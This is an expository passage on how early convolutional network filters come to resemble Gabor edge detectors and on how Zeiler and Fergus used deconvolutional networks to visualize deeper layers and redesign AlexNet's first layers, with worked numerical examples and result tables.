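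The timing suggests that the network learns the same non-Gaussian structure as ICA, but high kurtosis may accompany edge filters without causing them. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, trained a single ReLU unit to distinguish signals with long-range correlations from those with short-range ones. For one family of inputs, the filter became a wave across the whole input even though the kurtosis of the unit's responses was infinite.

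In experiments by Lufkin and colleagues, the distribution of individual input values better predicted the filter's shape. The filter became localized when these values had strongly negative excess kurtosis, as when every value is either −1 or 1, and became a wave when the excess kurtosis was strongly positive. An equation for the early part of training predicted the exact position of the filter's peak in 26 of 28 runs. ICA, by contrast, found localized filters even in data with positive excess kurtosis. The experiments show that localization can arise without a sparsity objective, but they used artificial, one-dimensional signals, and the model does not yet explain why filters prefer particular angles.

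The training task also affects which filters a network learns. Torralba and Weiss studied contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. They proved that sinusoidal filters are optimal for one form of this objective and a simple network when the alterations are basic ones such as shifts, added noise and blur. Networks with 256 filters, each 11×11 pixels like AlexNet's, learned waves that filled the filter.

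The filters became much more localized when the alterations included horizontal flips, crops of varying size and shape, and nonlinear color changes. Torralba and Weiss suggest that localized filters respond more consistently to images altered in these ways, although they did not prove it. The same photographs can therefore produce either wave filters or edge filters, depending on the training task.

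### Transfer between two halves of ImageNet

If the first layer mainly reflects the general statistics of photographs, a network trained on one set of categories should be able to use filters learned from another. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), using Caffe's version of AlexNet. They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained one network on each half. They then copied the first n layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. They did this for every n from 1 to 7 and repeated the experiment with four random divisions.

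Freezing layers can itself hurt performance, so a control network kept the first n layers of network B frozen and retrained the rest on B. Any drop in the control's performance comes from separating layers that had learned to work together, and any further drop in the transfer network comes from features that suit A better than B.

The network trained only on B ranked the correct category first for 62.5% of images. Copying the first one or two layers from A gave almost the same accuracy. Copying the third layer as well lowered accuracy slightly, and also copying layers 4 to 7 lowered it further. For layers 3 to 5, most of the loss also appeared in the control, so the main cause was separating layers that had been trained to work together. For layers 6 and 7, most of the loss occurred because the features were specialized for A.

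When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep learning, the transfer networks outperformed the original by an average of 1.6%. The control networks trained for just as long but did not show the same gain.

A random division leaves similar categories on both sides. ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, for example, so each half gets six or seven. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also separated 551 categories of mostly man-made things from 449 natural ones. With seven layers copied and frozen, accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 8% for the random division. Features from the dissimilar half still worked better than random filters. Accuracy fell quickly when the first one or two layers had random filters, and it was little better than chance with three or more random layers.

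The experiment shows that first-layer filters are interchangeable, at least between networks of the same design trained on different parts of ImageNet. The two networks could still have learned different filters that work equally well. However, Yosinski and colleagues report that edge filters and color blobs are so common in networks trained on photographs that people who see anything else suspect badly chosen training settings or a software bug.

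### The same frequencies with different networks and labels

Chowers and Weiss compared the filters themselves. They took the principal components uᵢ of the training patches, each of which corresponds roughly to one spatial frequency, and measured a layer's sensitivity to each component as

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²,

where w₁ to w_K are the layer's filters. The table gives the correlations between the resulting profiles. VGG11 and ResNet18 are later convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs, and CelebA contains faces.

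| VGG11 profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Correct and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Networks trained on random labels also develop the shared profile. They can memorize the labels, but no set of features can be especially suited to categories that don't exist, so the profile cannot depend on its usefulness for recognizing objects.

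Chowers and Weiss explain it with a formula for a simplified network without ReLUs. If sᵢ is the typical size of the patches' variation along component i, η the size of each training step and t the number of steps, then

eᵢ ∝ |1 − (1 − ηsᵢ²)ᵗ| / sᵢ.

After a few steps this is roughly proportional to sᵢ, so the filters respond mainly to coarse patterns, which vary most. After very many steps it approaches 1/sᵢ, which amplifies weak, fine patterns until all components contribute equally. This is whitening, which ICA requires as a first step. Real training stops between these two extremes, where the filters are most sensitive to middle frequencies.

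The formula's profiles had an average correlation of 0.90 with those of five networks trained on ImageNet, though Chowers and Weiss chose t to give a good fit. Another experiment supports their account more directly. The formula assumes that labels are unrelated to the strength of any single component, which is nearly true of ordinary categories. When Chowers and Weiss broke this assumption by sorting CIFAR-10 images into ten new categories according to the strength of one component, the correlation between the profiles for true and random labels fell to around zero.

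However, the profile does not capture a filter's shape. Mixing the filters in a layer by a rotation leaves every eᵢ unchanged, even if it turns clean edge filters into what looks like noise. *Natural Image Coding in V1* compares ICA filters with randomly chosen filters that also remove correlations. The random filters respond mainly to a band of frequencies but have no regular shape, and the ICA filters had no clear advantage over them in reducing redundancy. The formula accounts for the preferred frequencies, but the localized, oriented shape requires the non-Gaussian structure of photographs or a training task that produces it.

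Learned first-layer filters also matter more in some networks than in others. Chowers and Weiss froze random filters in the first layer of deep VGG networks and saw almost no loss in accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas Yosinski and colleagues found a drop in AlexNet. The sizes of the layers may explain the difference. Each of VGG's 64 filters covers only 27 input values (3×3×3), so even random filters preserve most of the information for later layers. AlexNet's 96 filters each cover 363 values and move four pixels at a time, so random ones probably lose much more.

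First layers are easier to compare than later ones because all networks receive the same kind of pixels in the same arrangement. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) points out that the meaning of each input to a deeper layer depends on what the units below happened to learn. Comparing deeper layers therefore requires aligning the two networks first.

### Patch filters in vision transformers

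A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and applies the same learned filters to each patch. This is a convolution whose stride equals the filter width, so the filters can be displayed as images, like AlexNet's. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design, instead shows the filters' principal components. These look like plausible building blocks for the fine structure of a patch, but they reveal little about the shapes of individual filters, because very different sets of filters can have the same principal components.

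The filters also vary with the training method. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström et al., 2025) reports that the filters of two vision transformers, DINOv2 and DeiT III, look qualitatively different. DINOv2 learns without labels, while DeiT III learns from labeled images.

Gabor filters can form even when a network divides the image into patches. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) shows the filters of ConvMixer, a convolutional network that begins with the same patch step. Many resemble Gabor functions or colored blobs, but some look like noise. They also seem more structured than the filters of MLP-Mixer, another patch-based network. All these comparisons rely on visual inspection, so nobody yet knows how much the transformers' filters differ by a measure like the one Chowers and Weiss used.

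### What the resemblance to cortex can support

The similarity between first-layer filters and simple cells is weak evidence that networks see as animals do, because many systems that work differently from animals also have such filters. *Spatio-Chromatic Adaptation via Higher-Order Canonical Correlation Analysis of Natural Images* lists sparse coding, ICA, k-means clustering and restricted Boltzmann machines among the methods that find Gabor-like features in natural images. Suppose that 99% of networks that see like animals have Gabor filters, and that 90% of other networks have them too. Finding the filters then multiplies the odds that a network sees like an animal by only 1.1.

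Models that represent images in different ways can also learn similar filters. In *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013) compared two models of simple cells that differed only in how they combined image components. In one model the components added up, while in the other they could hide one another, as objects do. Both models predicted many Gabor-like filters, but the second encoded images much more sparsely.

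Learned filters also differ from real cells when measured more closely. The patterns Olshausen and Field obtained were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while simple cells have a ratio of about 2. Ringach found important differences between ICA filters and simple cells in macaques, according to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*.

Comparing a network's responses with brain activity can also mislead. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) tested whether the images that differed most in V1 also differed most in a small network's first layer, using brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 photographs. An untrained network scored 0.053 and a trained one 0.022, but a later analysis reversed the order after standardizing the units' responses, so the ranking is unreliable.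 More importantly, a single brightness value for each image scored 0.054, so a network can match V1 as well as these networks did by tracking brightness, without edge filters.

The Gabor filters in AlexNet's first layer give little reason to expect that its later layers work like the later stages of an animal's visual pathway. Olshausen and Field said that their theory did not yet account for neurons at those stages, whose responses are highly nonlinear. The features in AlexNet's last layers did not transfer fully even between two halves of ImageNet.

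## How a deconvolutional network turns a deep activation into a picture

The statistics of photographs explain much about first-layer filters, but not what a particular unit in layer 4 or 5 responds to. To find that out, Zeiler and Fergus took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and traced the activation back down through the network to the pixels that had caused it. They used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which they and their colleagues had developed a few years earlier for a different purpose.

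### Deconvolutional networks before 2013

A convolutional network computes feature maps from an image. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks* (2010), described a model that works in the opposite direction and builds an image out of feature maps. It approximates each color channel y_c of an image by a sum of maps zₖ, each convolved with a learned filter f_kc. Training looks for the maps and filters that minimize

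C = (λ/2) Σ_c ‖Σₖ zₖ ∗ f_kc − y_c‖² + Σₖ |zₖ|.

As in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, the two terms penalize reconstruction error and activity, and training needs no labels. Here λ sets the balance between the terms. Unlike in sparse coding, the filters slide across a whole image instead of describing separate patches.

The name "deconvolutional network" refers to the step of finding the feature maps behind an image. Once the filters are known, this means undoing a convolution, much as software does when it sharpens a blurred photograph. A single pass through the filters can't recover the maps, so an optimizer has to search for them. For a 150×150 image, the search took 2.5 seconds in layer 1, 10 seconds in layer 2 and 55 seconds in layer 3.

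Each higher layer takes the feature maps of the layer below as its input. Zeiler and colleagues trained one three-layer model on photographs of fruit and vegetables and another on city scenes. Both learned Gabor-like filters in layer 1 and corners, junctions and curves in layer 2. The layer-3 filters were more varied and included boxes and groups of parallel lines. Displaying a layer-3 filter was easy because the model already computes pixels from feature maps.

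The 2010 model had no pooling. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, added max pooling and, with it, switches. A switch records which position in a pooling window held the largest value. On the way down, an unpooling step puts each value back in its recorded position and fills the rest of the window with zeros. For a given set of switches, the whole path from layer l to the reconstructed image ŷ is linear:

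ŷ = F₁U₁F₂U₂ … F_l z_l,

where each F is a convolution with one layer's filters and each U an unpooling step.

The team trained a four-layer version on 3,060 images from Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. To show what a feature had learned, they found its largest activation over the training set and projected it down to pixels with the switches from that image. For selected features, they showed the 25 largest activations. The original switches gave sharp reconstructions. When the team replaced them by spreading each value evenly over its window, the reconstructions blurred, and when they always put the value at the window's center, edges jittered.

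Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made early use of a deconvnet on a network already trained to classify images in their study of pooling, *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They replaced max pooling with a random choice in which stronger activations are more likely to be picked. Zeiler (2014), in *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, describes how they projected the third layer's response to a photograph of a horse back to pixels. When the pooling positions were drawn according to the activations, the pictures resembled those from max pooling, apart from small local distortions. Drawing the positions uniformly at random removed almost all of the structure, especially when the change affected the lower layers. Much of the detail in such a picture therefore comes from the photograph, through the switches.

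### From one activation back to pixels

In the ImageNet paper the deconvnet learns nothing of its own. It uses the filters of a trained convolutional network, and the procedure has six steps:

1. Run a photograph forward through the network and store the switches of every pooling layer.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool, using the stored switches.
4. Rectify, which means setting negative values to zero.
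5. Apply the transposed filters, which gives values for the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the signal reaches the pixels, skipping step 3 where a layer has no pooling.

In the forward pass, a filter combines a patch of values into one number. The transposed filter spreads one number over a patch by multiplying it by each weight, and the results are added where patches overlap. This is equivalent to flipping the filter vertically and horizontally and sliding it over the map. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, each layer-2 filter is 5×5 and takes input from all 96 first-layer maps, so one layer-2 activation becomes 5×5×96 = 2,400 values. These values pass through unpooling, rectification and the 96 transposed first-layer filters to become a small color picture.

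Zeiler and Fergus added the rectification because the ReLU makes every feature map nonnegative in the forward pass, so a valid reconstruction should be nonnegative too. They did not reverse the network's contrast normalization, which rescales each activation according to the activity of other maps.

The result is only an approximate reconstruction. A convolutional network learns its filters by classifying images rather than building them, as the 2010 and 2011 models did, so its transposed filters may not reproduce the layer below accurately. The picture is specific to one photograph and is not a sample from the network, which has no generative process. It also shows only one activation at a time. In the 2014 conference version of the paper, Zeiler and Fergus call this a general shortcoming because it leaves out the joint activity of a layer.

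### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an image is a single row of six pixels, (0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2), and a network has one filter, (−1, 2, −1), which responds to a bright pixel between darker ones. Moving the filter one pixel at a time gives (−1, 4, −1, −3). The ReLU changes this to (0, 4, 0, 0), and max pooling over windows of two gives (4, 0). The switch for the first window records that the 4 came from the second position.

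To project the 4 back, unpooling restores (0, 4, 0, 0). Rectification changes nothing, because no value is negative. The transposed filter then multiplies the 4 by each of the three weights and writes the results under the second to fourth pixels, which gives

(0, −4, 8, −4, 0, 0).

This picture shows where the bright pixel that activated the filter is and leaves out the 2 at the end of the row, which didn't contribute to the activation. The picture is the filter multiplied by 4, so it doesn't reproduce the patch's values of (1, 3, 1). Sending it forward through the filter would give 24 at that position instead of 4, so the transposed filter is not a true inverse.

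A deconvnet therefore shows little about a first-layer unit that a printout of its weights doesn't. The photograph determines only where the copy of the filter appears and how strong it is. In the second layer, the photograph also affects the shape of the reconstructed pattern. Suppose a second-layer unit adds the two pooled values. The table traces two images through the network and back.

| | Lines three pixels apart | Lines two pixels apart |
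|---|---|---|
| Image | (0, 3, 0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0) |
| After the ReLU | (6, 0, 0, 6) | (0, 6, 0, 6) |
| After pooling | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| Layer-2 activation | 12 | 12 |
| After unpooling | (12, 0, 0, 12) | (0, 12, 0, 12) |
| Picture | (−12, 24, −12, −12, 24, −12) | (0, −12, 24, −24, 24, −12) |

The unit has the same activation for both images, but each picture shows the pair of lines from its own image. Comparing the pictures shows that the distance between the lines can change somewhat without changing the unit's activation. If unpooling did not use the switches and instead split each value equally between the two positions, both images would produce the same picture, (−6, 6, 0, 0, 6, −6).

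### The relation to the gradient

The gradient of an activation with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which training uses to correct the weights, computes the gradient by passing a signal down through the layers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compared backpropagation with the deconvnet one operation at a time in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

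A deconvolutional network and backpropagation handle a convolution identically, because both apply the flipped filter. They also match at max pooling. A small change to a value that wasn't the maximum has no effect on the output, so backpropagation sends the gradient only to the position that supplied the maximum, which is the position the deconvolutional network's switch records.

They differ at the ReLU. Let X be the value that entered the ReLU on the way up and R the signal that arrives from above on the way down. The value that continues downward is

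- R if X > 0, and otherwise 0, for the gradient
- R if R > 0, and otherwise 0, for the deconvnet.

According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), backpropagation masks values based on the original activations, while the deconvnet masks them based on the activity coming from the higher layer. A later method, guided backpropagation, applies both masks. The table shows the difference between the gradient and the deconvnet for three units.

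| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the way up (X) | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal from above (R) | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Passed down by the gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Passed down by the deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Unit 1 was active and lowered the activation under study. The gradient keeps that information but the deconvnet discards it, so a deconvnet picture leaves out features that lowered the activation. Unit 2 was inactive because the ReLU had set its −1 to zero, so it contributed nothing to the activation. The deconvnet still passes a signal back through unit 2, so the pattern that unit 2 detects can appear in the picture even though the photograph didn't activate the unit.

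Zeiler and Fergus also tried the gradient's rule at the ReLU but didn't adopt it because the pictures were "significantly less clear." Clearer pictures aren't necessarily more accurate, though. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that the deconvnet's pictures are clear because it partly recovers the input image, regardless of the network's decision.

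In a purely linear network, the deconvnet and the gradient would agree up to scale. They also agree up to scale in the six-pixel example, where the gradient of the activation is (0, −1, 2, −1, 0, 0) and the deconvnet's picture is four times that, because the deconvnet starts from the activation's value of 4 and backpropagation starts from 1. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the two methods differ at the ReLU and also at the contrast normalization, which backpropagation would pass through and the deconvnet skips.

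### Saliency maps

Because backpropagation works from any layer, Simonyan and colleagues could start from the final score for a category, such as "dog," instead of from a convolutional feature map. Near a given photograph I₀, the score S_c for category c is approximately a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

The vector w has three values for each pixel, one per color channel. A saliency map shows the largest of the three in absolute terms:

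M[i, j] = max over colors k of |w[i, j, k]|.

A pixel whose gradient is 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue has a saliency of 0.5. One backward pass produces the saliency map for the whole image, but Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps from ten crops and reflections of each photograph.

A bright point in the map marks a pixel where a small change would strongly affect the score. Because the formula takes absolute values, the map does not show whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the score. Deconvnet pictures keep signs and colors, which is one reason they look more like pieces of a photograph.

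Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to find objects. They treated the most salient 5% of pixels as part of the object and the least salient 30% as background, then used a segmentation program to assign the remaining pixels by color. They drew a box around the largest resulting region to estimate the object's location. In the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, this method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

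Simonyan and colleagues trained their network only on category labels, not object locations. It still did better than the group's 2012 entry, which was trained on object locations and had an error of 50.0% on the same data. The saliency maps must therefore carry information about location, although the color segmentation also contributed. Simonyan and colleagues added the segmentation because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

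### What the pictures showed in layers 2 to 5

Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to their own network, which resembles AlexNet but has smaller first-layer filters with a shorter stride. They chose feature maps at random from layers 2 to 5, found each map's nine strongest activations across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and projected each activation separately back to pixel space. They printed each group of nine pictures beside the corresponding patches of the original photographs. The table summarizes what they saw, and its second column lists the receptive-field sizes calculated for their network with the formula.

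| Layer | Region of the image (pixels) | Patterns in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | corners and other combinations of edges and colors |
| 3 | 75 | textures such as mesh, and text |
| 4 | 107 | parts typical of certain categories, such as dog faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | 139 | whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

Some of this progression happens because the regions grow. A layer-2 unit receives input from at most 27×27 pixels, an area too small to contain most of the objects in a 224-pixel photograph. But size alone doesn't explain why the later layers respond to particular kinds of object, since a unit with a wide receptive field could just as well detect a larger patch of texture.

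Showing nine activations instead of one preferred image also indicates how much the inputs that activate a feature map can vary. The nine pictures in each group closely resembled one another, but they differed more in the higher layers. For example, dogs in several poses could activate the same layer-5 map.

The photograph patches varied more than the projections because a patch includes everything within the receptive field, relevant or not. The clearest example is a map in layer 5 whose nine patches seemed to have little in common. Their projections showed the grass in the background and left out the foreground objects.

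The projections also exaggerate some parts of an object, such as the eyes and noses of dogs. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that these parts help the network tell categories apart, because training for classification shapes the filters and these parts contribute most to the activation.

Choosing the feature maps at random guards against showing only the most impressive ones, though the named examples are still a selection. A layer-5 map has 13×13 positions, which makes about 8.5 million activations over the validation set, and the nine shown are the strongest of these. The pictures may not show what causes the map's weaker responses.

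The same progression appears in Zeiler's thesis for a network with 11×11 first-layer filters, a stride of 4 and much larger layers 3 to 5. Its layer 3 again responded to mesh patterns, and also to grilles. Maps in layer 4 responded to children's faces and to the noses of bears and koalas, and one in layer 5 again responded to keyboards. The hierarchy therefore doesn't depend on smaller first-layer filters, although both networks were trained on ImageNet and have the same number of layers.

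### When the features formed during training

Zeiler and Fergus also used the deconvnet to track how features changed during training. They saved the network after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. For each feature map in a random subset, they projected the strongest activation over the whole training set at each of these epochs.

The lower layers converged within a few epochs, but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a network should train until it has fully converged. They trained theirs for 70 epochs, which took about 12 days on one GPU.

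The early appearance of first-layer features fits Ricci and colleagues' later measurements of AlexNet. Zeiler and Fergus processed 128 images per step, so one epoch took about 10,000 steps. If Ricci and colleagues used a similar number of images per step, the Gabor filters they measured would have formed within the first epoch.

The pictures are a rough guide to how fast a feature changes, because each one depends on a single photograph. If two photographs activate a map almost equally, a slight change in the weights can switch which one activates it most, and the picture then changes abruptly. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the sudden jumps in their sequences to such switches. They judged by eye when a layer had settled. They also lowered the learning rate by hand whenever the validation error stopped falling, so their figure of 40 to 50 epochs may not apply to other training schedules.

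### Classifiers trained on each layer

If later layers detect parts of objects and whole objects, their outputs should be more useful for recognizing new categories. Zeiler and Fergus tested this on Caltech-101 and on Caltech-256, a larger collection with 256 categories. They kept the first n layers of their ImageNet network unchanged and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the output of layer n. A linear SVM separates categories using weighted sums of its inputs, so it can succeed only if the layer's output already largely separates them. To keep the test fair, they first removed the few ImageNet training photographs that also appear in the Caltech collections and retrained the network.

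| Layer supplying the features | Caltech-101 accuracy (30 training images per category) | Caltech-256 accuracy (60 training images per category) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Accuracy rises with every layer up to layer 5. After that, it continues to rise on Caltech-256 but levels off on Caltech-101, where the difference between layers 5 and 7 is within the margin of error. The improvement does not come from having more features, since layer 7 supplies only 4,096 values per image, while layer 1 supplies 290,400 after pooling (96 maps of 55×55).

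A network of the same design trained only on Caltech-101 reached 46.5% accuracy. An SVM on the first layer of the ImageNet network did about as well, which suggests that edges and color blobs alone are of limited use for naming objects. An SVM on layer 5 scored almost ten percentage points higher than one on layer 4, perhaps partly because max pooling follows layer 5 but not layer 4.

These results are consistent with Yosinski and colleagues' finding that later layers transfer less well, because that experiment compared transferred features with ones learned from hundreds of thousands of images of the target categories. Caltech-101 supplies 30 images per category, far too few to learn good features from scratch. Later layers can be more specialized for ImageNet and still provide the best features available for a small collection of similar photographs.

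The classifiers provide numerical evidence, independent of how anyone interprets the pictures, that category information becomes easier to extract in higher layers. They measure a whole layer at once, so they don't confirm what any single feature map detects.

### Shifted, enlarged and rotated images

The pictures also suggested that higher layers tolerate more variation in the image. To measure this, Zeiler and Fergus altered five photographs, which showed a lawn mower, a Shih Tzu, an African crocodile, an African grey parrot and an entertainment center. According to the plots in Zeiler's thesis, they shifted the photographs vertically by up to about 60 pixels in either direction, enlarged them by a factor of up to about 1.8, and rotated them through almost a full turn. They then computed the Euclidean distance between the feature vectors of each altered image and its original in layers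 1 and 7.

Even small changes had a dramatic effect in layer 1 but a smaller one in layer 7, where the distance grew roughly in proportion to the size of the shift or enlargement. The network's probability for the correct label was stable under shifts and enlargements, but generally not under rotation. The entertainment center was an exception, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to its rotational symmetry.

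The distances in the two layers are not directly comparable because the layers have different numbers of units and different typical activations. The shapes of the curves are more informative. A steep rise followed by a plateau, as in layer 1, means that a small shift changes the response about as much as a large one, as one would expect from filters that detect an edge in one place and miss it a pixel or two away. A gradual rise, as in layer 7, means that similar images produce similar responses.

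The training images may explain some of the difference between shifts and rotations. Zeiler and Fergus trained on 224×224 crops from the corners and center of 256×256 images, along with their mirror images. The same object therefore appeared in positions up to 32 pixels apart, but this procedure never produced a rotated copy. Max pooling also absorbs small shifts and does nothing comparable for large rotations. The test used only five photographs and one network, so it can't separate these causes. Zeiler and Fergus left the test out of the 2014 conference version of their paper.

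## The faults that the pictures exposed in AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus pictured a revised version of AlexNet layer by layer. They had started with the original design, looked at its first two layers, and changed both because of what they saw. Their pictures of layer 1 show the filters themselves, and their pictures of layer 2 come from the deconvnet.

### What looked wrong

AlexNet's first layer seemed to contain filters for very fine patterns, such as stripes one or two pixels wide, and for very coarse ones, such as color blobs that barely change across 11 pixels, with little in between. No filter matches a pattern of intermediate width well, so later layers have to detect it from weaker responses.

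Some filters also looked "dead." Zeiler and Fergus don't define the word, but the ReLU is one thing that could stop a filter from learning. If a filter's sum is negative at every position in every photograph, the ReLU turns all its outputs into zeros. The gradient for the filter's weights is then zero too, so training can't change those weights. A filter that looks dead may not be, however, since faint filters can still matter.

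The pictures of layer 2 contained aliasing artifacts, false coarse patterns that appear when a fine pattern is sampled at points too far apart. Zeiler and Fergus blamed them on the first layer's stride of 4.

Zeiler and Fergus capped the size of each filter's weights because some filters dominated the others in their own training runs. They printed a grid of filters from a run without the cap, in which one filter overwhelms the rest. If a filter is at four times the limit, the program multiplies every weight by 0.25, so the filter keeps its pattern but responds a quarter as strongly. Zeiler and Fergus considered the cap crucial in the first layer because its inputs are large, with pixel values from about −128 to 128.

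Zeiler and Fergus made all these judgments by eye. They didn't count the dead filters or measure how many filters respond to each frequency, so the size of the gap at middle frequencies is uncertain. Aliasing is easier to assess because it follows from the size of the stride.

### How a stride of 4 creates false patterns

Suppose an image contains a grating, a pattern of stripes, whose brightness repeats every 5 pixels. The table compares it with a coarser grating that repeats every 20 pixels. Both have a brightness of 1 at their peaks and −1 at their troughs.

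| Position (pixels) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of 5 pixels | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 |
| Period of 20 pixels | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 | −0.81 |

The two gratings have the same values at positions 0, 4, 8 and 12, so sampling only every 4 pixels gives the same values for both. Sampling every 2 pixels also includes positions 2, 6 and 10, where they differ.

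For a grating with period p and samples s pixels apart, the false period is

p′ = s / |s/p − k|,

where k is the whole number nearest to s/p. With p = 5 and s = 4, s/p is 0.8 and k is 1, so p′ = 4/0.2 = 20. With s = 2, s/p is 0.4 and k is 0, so the formula returns the true period of 5. In general, sampling preserves a grating only if its period is more than twice the distance between samples. The limit is 8 pixels for a stride of 4 and 4 pixels for a stride of 2.

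The same thing happens to the output of a filter. As a striped filter slides across a matching grating, its sum rises and falls once every 5 pixels. AlexNet computes only every fourth sum, so the feature map contains a wave that repeats every 20 pixels. Layer 2 can still detect fine stripes, because the wave appears in the map of a fine-striped filter, but the pattern of strong and weak responses in that map is misleading. If the period of the stripes shrinks from 5 pixels to 4.5, the false period grows from 20 pixels to 36. At exactly 4 pixels, the response is the same everywhere.

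Aliasing affects many of AlexNet's first-layer filters. The layer applies its 11-pixel-wide filters every 4 pixels, which is too far apart to sample patterns with a period shorter than 8 pixels without aliasing. A pattern with a period of 8 pixels completes fewer than one and a half cycles across a filter, so any filter with more cycles than that is affected.

A stride of 2 doesn't fully remove the problem, because max pooling samples the maps again. In Zeiler and Fergus's design, the pooled outputs lie 4 pixels apart. For the grating with a period of 5 pixels, an ideal filter followed by a ReLU and pooling gives the sequence 1, 0.31, 1, 0.31, 1, which repeats every five outputs, or 20 pixels, so the false period returns. In AlexNet, where pooled outputs lie 8 pixels apart, the same sequence takes 40 pixels to repeat. The smaller stride keeps the grating intact in the first layer's maps,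 but some aliasing can still reach layer 2.

The deconvnet may also add artifacts of its own. When it projects activations back to pixels, it places copies of the first-layer filters at intervals equal to the stride. Along a row, 11-pixel filters placed every 4 pixels cover three out of every four pixels three times and the remaining one twice. This uneven overlap can produce a faint grid even if the activations contain no false pattern. Filters 7 pixels wide placed every 2 pixels cover pixels alternately three and four times, which is somewhat more even. The new network's layer-2 pictures may therefore look cleaner partly because of how the deconvnet draws them.

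### The new first and second layers

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. They also used a stride of 2 in layer 2, compared with 1 in AlexNet. The table compares the two designs. Its multiplication and weight counts are calculated from the published sizes and exclude bias terms.

| | AlexNet | Zeiler and Fergus |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-1 filters | 96, each 11×11 | 96, each 7×7 |
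| Layer-1 stride | 4 | 2 |
| Layer-1 maps | 55×55 | 110×110 |
| Layer-1 maps after pooling | 27×27 | 55×55 |
| Layer-2 stride | 1 | 2 |
| Layer-2 maps | 27×27 | 26×26 |
| Layer-3 maps | 13×13 | 13×13 |
| Multiplications in layer 1 | 105 million | 171 million |
| Multiplications in layer 2 | 224 million | 415 million |
| Weights in all convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 3.7 million |

The new first layer has 14,112 weights, fewer than AlexNet's 34,848, but it applies them at four times as many positions, so it does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic. After pooling, it passes 290,400 numbers to layer 2, compared with 69,984 in AlexNet. This fits Zeiler and Fergus's statement that the new design retains much more information.

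The larger stride in layer 2 then reduces the maps to almost the same size as AlexNet's. AlexNet and the new network reduce the image by the same overall factor by the end of layer 2, but the new network does less of this in the first step. In *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues gave their version of this design a stride of 2 in layer 2 to keep the computing time reasonable.

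Zeiler and Fergus report that the new first-layer filters are more distinctive and that fewer of them look dead. They saw no aliasing artifacts in the new second-layer pictures.

### The drop in error

Before testing the new design, Zeiler and Fergus trained a replica of AlexNet. Its top-5 error was within 0.1 percentage points of the published value, so a poor copy doesn't explain the difference in error between the two designs. The table gives error rates in percent. A dash means the paper reports no value.

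| Network | Top-1, validation | Top-5, validation | Top-5, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as published | 40.7 | 18.2 | – |
| AlexNet, replica | 40.5 | 18.1 | – |
| New design | 38.4 | 16.5 | – |
| New design, larger layers 3 to 5 | 37.5 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| Five AlexNets, as published | 38.1 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Five networks of the new design | 36.7 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| These five and the larger one | 36.0 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

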